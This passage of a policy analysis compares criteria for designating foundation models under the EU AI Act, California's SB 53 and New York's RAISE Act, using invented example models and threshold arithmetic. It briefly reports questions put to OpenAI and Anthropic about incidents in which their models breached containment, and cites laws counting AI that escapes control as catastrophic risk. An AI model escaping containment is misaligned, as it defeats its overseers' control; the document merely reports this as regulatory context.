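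### When the list of high-risk uses changes

The count of high-risk applications also depends on a legal list that can change while the models and applications stay the same. In the Council of the European Union note of October 2023, the Presidency proposed both counting high-risk applications and changing which applications were high-risk. It suggested dropping tools that check whether travel documents are genuine and some that analyse crime data, and treating emotion recognition as high-risk in settings where the negotiators decided not to ban it.

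The final Act requires the Commission to reconsider the high-risk uses in Annex III every year. It must also review the eight broad areas that contain them, such as employment and education, by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that, according to RGPD's *Article 112 Evaluation and review*.

The Commission completed the first yearly review on 20 May 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission had missed an August 2025 deadline. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) draws on discussions with member states, 547 responses to a public consultation and a study of news reports about AI incidents. Around a fifth of respondents suggested additions to Annex III, but many member states thought it was too early to change the list because its rules did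 not yet apply.

For the incident study, the Commission sorted 3,791 entries from an OECD database, covering January 2024 to May 2025. It chose about 30 per cent for closer analysis, and a third of those, about 380, fell within the areas of Annex III. The uses listed there already covered many of these incidents, but a considerable number did not clearly match any listed use. The entries were often too short to classify with confidence, and the newest were almost a year old when the Commission published its findings.

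The Commission proposed no change to Annex III, but it identified several uses to watch:

- screening of tenants, and access to private services such as telephone and energy contracts;
- insurance other than life and health insurance;
- debt collection;
- AI companions and chatbots for mental health support;
- systems that keep critical infrastructure running but are not safety components;
- political disinformation.

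Companions and mental health chatbots matter most for the Presidency's metric because developers commonly build them on foundation models. For example, a model might support 80 high-risk applications and 60 mental health chatbots. If the Commission added such chatbots to Annex III, the count would rise from 80 to 140 without any change in how people used the model. With a threshold of 100, the model's provider would then face stricter duties.

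The metric's sensitivity to changes in the list of high-risk applications is partly an advantage. If evidence shows that mental health chatbots cause serious harm, a model behind 60 of them deserves more attention, and the metric would reflect that without a separate decision about the model. But expanding the list could also push dozens of models over a threshold the regulator chose for a shorter list. The regulator would need to review the threshold each time the list changed and give providers time to prepare.

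### Who can update the criteria

The Commission can change several parts of the Act through delegated acts, which are faster than ordinary legislation. The Commission adopts these itself, and they take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or within six if either asks for more time. LexisNexis notes that delegated acts may change only non-essential parts of a law.

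Article 51, in the version at ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons, but sets no deadline. Article 52 lets the Commission specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission could therefore announce that a data set of more than 30 trillion tokens weighs strongly in favour of designation. Adding a count of high-risk applications would be riskier, because a provider could argue that this creates a new criterion instead of updating an existing one.

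The Commission has less freedom over the list of high-risk uses. It may add a use only if it falls within the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Adding a new area requires a new law. The Commission may remove a use only if it shows that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not reduce overall protection.

| Part of the Act | How it can change | Situation in early December 2026 |
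|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Delegated act | Revision tentatively planned for 2026, none reported |
| Annex XIII criteria, including data size and users | Delegated act | Further detail put off |
| High-risk uses within existing areas | Delegated act | First review proposed no change |
| Areas of high-risk use | New law | Review due by August 2028 |

### The 2026 priorities and what followed

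Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that, as of July 2025, the Commission intended to brief member states in September on plans to update the compute threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision.

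*AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described six studies from the Commission's Joint Research Centre that proposed several possible thresholds for models with systemic risk and methods for calculating compute.

Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) gives more detail on the Commission's internal list of priorities from February 2026. The Commission tentatively scheduled a delegated act on the compute threshold for that year but postponed further rules on the other designation criteria. It also planned no early update to the technical documentation that providers must prepare, so they can keep reporting data size in "data points" of their choice. Simmons & Simmons and LexisNexis both rely on the report by Bertuzzi, who saw the list, so their accounts do not independently confirm it.

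Two months later, in April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. No adopted act was publicly known by early December.

The scientific panel that advises the AI Office has so far concentrated on subjects other than the compute threshold and training data volume. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes discussions on 23 November about evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The panel had also helped write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models breached containment. The Commission mentions neither criterion, though work on evaluations could eventually provide evidence for revising both.

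Meanwhile, amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 became law in less than eight months through ordinary legislation, supposedly the slower route. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the high-risk rules and banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission's review in May had identified such systems as a possible gap in the existing bans. A legal power to update a criterion quickly therefore does not guarantee that anyone will use it, particularly when governments and experts disagree about whether to raise or lower the number.

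### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Hooker proposes using a percentile instead of a fixed number to remove the need for these decisions. Stricter duties might apply, for example, to the top 5 per cent of models released each year, preferably ranked by an index of several measures. This would keep the threshold current, but it would not make data volume a better indicator of capability. A ranking by data volume alone would still have placed the small model Qwen3-0.6B among the top models of 2025.

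The law would also have to specify which models to rank. Laufer and colleagues counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, most of which no legislator would want to regulate, and the top 5 per cent would still include 93,000 models. Restricting the ranking to models trained from scratch would help, but the regulator would then need exact token counts for all of them, and the EU's public summaries give only broad ranges.

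Developers would also lose some certainty. A company can estimate before training whether its model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP or 30 trillion tokens, but it cannot know whether the model will be in the top 5 per cent, because that depends on what competitors release in the same year.

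## Trade-offs when the criteria are compared and combined

Compute and data volume give early warning, while the numbers of high-risk applications and users measure actual use. Legislators therefore have to choose between these criteria or combine them. The table applies the five tests to all four criteria.

| Test | Training compute | Training data volume | Dependent high-risk applications | User numbers |
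|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it track its target? | Fairly well for general capability, poorly for impact | Weakly, since developers train small models on huge amounts of text | Well for influence on decisions about people, not at all for capability | Well for direct use, poorly for people whom a system judges |
| When is it known? | Before training | Before training | Months or years after release | Weeks or months after release |
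| Can it be measured? | Yes, usually to within a factor of two | Only with a detailed counting rule | Not until a register names the underlying model | Yes, with some double counting |
| Can it be manipulated? | With difficulty, except by building on other models | Easily, without a detailed counting rule | Yes, by refusing customers | Yes, by splitting users between versions |
| Does it stay valid? | Only with frequent updates | Only with frequent updates, and the link to capability is weakening | The link lasts, but the number must follow the market | The link lasts, but the number must follow the market |

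Compute does at least as well as data volume on every test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also prefers compute among measures of the resources used to develop a model, because dataset size and monetary cost are hard to calibrate across developers.

Legislators have nonetheless considered using monetary cost. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a threshold of $100 million in training costs. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, the 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues object that there is no agreement on whether such a figure should include salaries and experiments. A fixed sum also buys about 35 per cent more compute every year.

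### Five models under four criteria

Five example models show where each criterion fails. Their figures are invented, except that the small model has the size and token count of Qwen3-0.6B. Training compute is estimated as C ≈ 6ND, plus the compute used in any later training.

- The **leading model** is a closed model with 500 billion active parameters, released a month ago.
- The **keyboard model** is very small and suggests the next word on phones.
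- The **hiring model** is several years old, has 70 billion parameters and runs inside 400 hiring and credit tools.
- The **biology model** has 10 billion parameters, learned from genetic sequences, and could help an expert make a virus more dangerous.
- The **reasoning model** began as another company's open model, with 30 billion active parameters. Its developer spent a further 3 × 10²³ FLOP on reinforcement learning, and it now comes close to the leading model in science and programming.

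| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Training tokens | High-risk applications | EU users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 50 trillion | 5 | 20 million |
| Keyboard | 1.3 × 10²³ | 36 trillion | 0 | 15 million |
| Hiring | 8.4 × 10²³ | 2 trillion | 400 | 40,000 |
| Biology | 3 × 10²³ | 5 trillion | 0 | 500 |
| Reasoning | 3 × 10²⁴ | 15.3 trillion | 2 | 200,000 |

Suppose that every model except the keyboard model needs stricter duties, the hiring model because of its impact and the other three because of what they can do. The thresholds are 10²⁵ FLOP (the EU's figure), 10 trillion tokens, 100 high-risk applications and 10 million users.

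| Criterion | Correctly caught | Over-inclusion | Under-inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Leading | None | Hiring, biology, reasoning |
| Data volume | Leading, reasoning | Keyboard | Hiring, biology |
| High-risk applications | Hiring | None | Leading, biology, reasoning |
| Users | Leading | Keyboard | Hiring, biology, reasoning |

Data volume identifies the most models that need stricter duties, but partly by luck. The reasoning model passes the threshold of 10 trillion tokens only because the count includes the text another company used to train the base model. That base model would have passed the threshold before it could reason well. If the law counted only the 0.3 trillion tokens that the second company added, the reasoning model would fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold enough to exclude the keyboard model would also exclude the reasoning model.

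The scores also depend on what the criteria are meant to find. In this example, the count of high-risk applications classifies every model correctly if the aim is to find models with great influence on decisions about people. Compute still misses two models out of three when the aim is to find dangerous capabilities. User numbers miss the hiring model because they include only its 40,000 recruiters and loan officers, not the people it helps them judge.

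All four criteria miss the biology model. A lower threshold for this type of model, such as the 10²³ FLOP in the revoked US executive order, would catch it. Legislators have also set lower thresholds for specific categories in other fields. According to the California report, the US Clean Air Act requires chemical plants and certain other facilities to get a permit if they emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, while the threshold for all other facilities is 250 tons.

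In the EU, a lower threshold might not be enough, because the AI Act's stricter duties apply only to general-purpose models. The same condition could exempt the keyboard model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, fewer than the one billion mentioned in a recital that Burden and colleagues quote.

### Three ways to combine criteria

Legislators can make any one criterion sufficient, require all of them, or use a criterion that is easy to measure as a screen and let a regulator judge the models that meet it. *Drawing Lines*, Bommasani's essay for Stanford CRFM, suggests that mixed approaches might be more robust than any single criterion, but does not work one out.

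If meeting any one criterion is enough, the law covers the leading, hiring and reasoning models, but also the keyboard model. Compared with using compute alone, under-inclusion falls from three models to one, while over-inclusion rises from none to one. Over-inclusion can grow quickly as legislators add criteria. For example, if four criteria each wrongly cover 5 per cent of ordinary models and their errors are independent, together they wrongly cover 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent.

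None of the five models meets all four criteria. Even the leading model falls short, because only five high-risk applications use it so far. If each criterion separately identifies 80 per cent of the models that need stricter duties, and their errors are again independent, requiring all four identifies 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, and misses the other 59 per cent. In practice the errors overlap, because a model trained with a lot of compute is usually trained on a lot of data as well, so both effects are smaller than they would be with independent errors.

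The regulator can exempt a model that the screen flags if it does not need stricter duties, but it never examines a model that the screen misses. A screen set at 10²⁵ FLOP would flag only the leading model. A screen set at 10²³ FLOP would flag all five, and a competent regulator would then exempt the keyboard model.

| Rule | Models under stricter duties | Over-inclusion | Under-inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
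| Any one criterion suffices | Leading, keyboard, hiring, reasoning | Keyboard | Biology |
| All four criteria required | None | None | Leading, hiring, biology, reasoning |
| Screen at 10²⁵ FLOP, then judgment | Leading | None | Hiring, biology, reasoning |
| Screen at 10²³ FLOP, then judgment | Leading, hiring, biology, reasoning | None | None |

The low screen looks perfect only because the exercise has five models. Erben and colleagues' forecasts ranged from 25 to 2,007 models exceeding even 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026. If 1,000 models passed a screen and each review took 20 working days, the regulator would need about 90 full-time reviewers.

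Several narrower screens would take less work. A model could go to the regulator if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or more than 10²³ FLOP on biological data, or if more than 100 high-risk applications depended on it. These thresholds would catch the leading, biology and hiring models. To catch the reasoning model, the regulator could investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute, which Erben and colleagues propose as a way to detect false reports. None of these screens would flag the keyboard model.

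Under this approach, meeting any one criterion is enough to trigger a review, but nothing more. If a model is included unnecessarily, the company has some paperwork to do and the regulator spends some time on the review, instead of years of audits. However, companies cannot be sure of the outcome until the regulator decides. The result would also be less clear-cut in practice, because these screens were designed with the five models in mind.

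### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York both use training compute as a criterion and add a revenue condition for the heavier duties. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of September 2025, applies to developers of foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments.

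New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a more complicated test. A model had to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the law also covered smaller models distilled from such a model, if their compute cost more than $5 million.

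Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026, she signed amendments that bring the law closer to California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026) and cut the maximum penalties (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

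| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, first version | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Test for large developers | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $100 million spent in total on training frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
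| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The first version of New York's law shows how a rule with two conditions can weaken over time. It set thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million, and a model had to meet both. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million. At that price, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million, so the $100 million condition was stricter and the effective compute threshold was about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the same money buys 35 per cent more compute each year, that threshold would rise to about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after three years without any change to the law.

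The alternative route for distilled models was a sensible attempt to reduce under-inclusion, but the New York State Senate's text of the amended law no longer contains it. The route would not have covered the reasoning model even if the developer had trained it on a frontier model's answers, because the model's entire training cost too little to qualify, at about $2.1 million (assuming $7 million per 10²⁵ FLOP).

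Both current laws cover only the leading model. The laws target catastrophic risk, which they define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a weapon or an AI system that escapes control. Leaving out the hiring model is consistent with that purpose, but leaving out the biology and reasoning models makes the laws under-inclusive. The biology model is excluded both because it uses too little compute and because the laws cover only models with broad training data and general abilities.

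California's legislators knowingly accepted some under-inclusion rather than burden smaller companies too early. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

SB 53 only partly follows California's June 2025 expert report. The report advises against using compute alone and says that, if legislators use it at all, it may work best as a low-cost first filter to identify companies that warrant closer attention. Under SB 53, the duties apply without an agency first examining the company more closely. Like Bommasani, the report also cautions against generic measures of company size, which could miss a small developer such as DeepSeek. SB 53's revenue condition carries this risk, but only for the heavier duties.

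Another recommendation was that legislators should be able to replace a metric, not just change its threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update SB 53's definitions. It must favour definitions that companies can apply early and easily and that outsiders can verify. A switch to counting dependent high-risk applications is therefore unlikely, since no developer can count them before training.

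### Research for and against compute as a screen

In recent work, researchers mostly agree that compute should not be the only criterion for identifying highly capable foundation models. They disagree about how many important models screening by compute would miss, which depends partly on what regulators are looking for.

Erben and colleagues want to use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, instead of every model that reaches a fixed level of danger. Compute has a good record for that purpose. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2018 to 2024, and Erben and colleagues judge that this outpaced improvements in efficiency, although efficiency is hard to measure. The newest frontier models therefore still tended to use the most compute. Developers would also know how much compute a model will use early enough to notify the regulator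 three to four weeks before training.

The study recommends raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because 10²⁵ would cover many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. It also suggests reviewing the threshold twice a year. The change would not affect the result for any of the five invented models, but it would leave some strong real models further below the limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is just under the current threshold but only about a tenth of the proposed one.

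Hooker argues that no government has justified choosing a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations over any other number. When she published her essay in July 2024, no model in use met the US threshold, but far smaller models were already producing toxic text and leaking private data. Erben and colleagues reply that the AI Act lets the Commission designate individual models as risky even if they fall below the threshold. This is a good answer in principle, but the Commission has not yet publicly used that power.

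Reasoning models pose a more serious problem. Erben and colleagues warn that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept improving the same base models through further training that uses little compute. In 2025 they saw no sign that this was happening across the industry. However, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the extra training a model needs to benefit from longer reasoning can raise performance significantly with very little data and compute. California and New York include the base model's compute in the total, so a company cannot report only its own small addition. This does not help when the base model and the addition together stay below the threshold.

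Compute used after training, or inference compute, raises a similar difficulty. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that neither the EU threshold nor the former US one accounts for this, and concludes that training compute is useful as a first screen but not as a complete system of regulation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference compute in any measure of performance. Erben and colleagues would leave it out of thresholds for developers, because customers decide how much to use.

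Leaving inference compute out of a screen for highly capable models seems right, since its total would mostly measure popularity. A chatbot that answers a billion easy questions could use far more compute than a model that works for a day on one dangerous problem. Regulators could instead test each model with ample reasoning time, which would show what a determined user could get from it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best performance on a broad set of benchmarks. The definition avoids compute, and the paper gives pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that can go wrong. The reasoning model would meet this definition, but only testing could show that, so the definition cannot replace an early screen.

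The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, takes a position between the two camps. It calls compute an excellent initial filter and recommends adding capability evaluations, exemptions and different levels of duty. Initial filtering is probably the best use of compute, if the regulator also has other ways to find models. Otherwise the biology and reasoning models would never undergo the evaluations that could reveal their dangers.

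### Matching duties to the reason for selection

The California report recommends choosing a threshold that fits the purpose of the rule. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) make the same point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* using algorithmic discrimination, which involves substantially different systems and companies from other AI risks. The duties a rule imposes must also fit its purpose. If California added a threshold of 100 dependent high-risk applications to SB 53 as another trigger, the provider of a hiring model that met it would have to publish assessments of weapons and loss-of-control risks, which would not help job applicants.

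Tests of dangerous capabilities and protection against theft suit the leading, biology and reasoning models. The hiring model would probably pass such tests easily, so it needs other duties.

Advance notice of changes to a foundation model gives the makers of dependent high-risk applications time to adjust. Suppose a hiring tool rejects everyone who scores below 60 out of 100, and the provider replaces the underlying model without notice. If the new version scores applicants 5 points lower on average, the tool will reject some people it would have accepted before. With three months' notice and access to both versions, the tool's maker could score the same applicants with each version and adjust the cut-off.

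A duty of continuity would cover outages and withdrawals. The provider might have to keep an old version running for six months after announcing its retirement, and tell customers how quickly it expects to restore service after a failure. The duty matters most for hosted models, since companies that run their own copies can keep using them in either case.

Bias testing suits both kinds of release, and doing part of it centrally could save money. For illustration, if a thorough test costs €20,000, the makers of 400 tools would spend €8 million testing the same model separately. If the provider instead spent €200,000 on one larger test and each maker spent €5,000 checking its own tool, the total would be €2.2 million. The individual checks would still be necessary because fine-tuning and prompts can change a model's biases.

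A law built this way would have two independent categories instead of a single series of tiers. The hiring model would belong only to the dependence category. The leading model would start in the capability category and also join the dependence category once 100 hiring and credit tools had adopted it.

### The case against a second category

As Google objected in 2023, the AI Act already regulates high-risk systems directly. The makers of hiring and credit tools also know their own applicants and cut-offs, which matter as much for fairness as the model does. Regulators could reasonably wait until the existing rules apply in December 2027 and see how well they work before adding duties for the model's provider.

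A second category would also cost money. The regulator would need more staff and a reliable register of AI dependencies. Providers would pass some of their costs on to the developers who build on their models. If the new duties cost a provider €2 million a year and the developers of 100 high-risk applications split the full cost equally, each application's developer would pay €20,000 a year.

Legal uncertainty may be the most serious objection to a category based on dependent applications. A provider could enter the category because of products it had never heard of, and then dispute how the regulator counted them. In the EU, legislators would probably have to amend the AI Act, since its definition of systemic risk refers only to risks from advanced capabilities. Companies also benefit when jurisdictions share a definition, as New York's move towards California's test shows. The new category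 would give them a separate test to apply in the EU.

These objections are stronger against a full set of new duties than against a few narrow ones. A hosted provider can announce changes and share bias results at modest cost, and small software companies have little power to demand either in a contract. But no study has measured how much harm such duties would prevent, and the EU register does not yet contain the data needed to set a sensible threshold. If legislators first added a field for the underlying model to the register, they could collect a year or two of counts before deciding on a second category.
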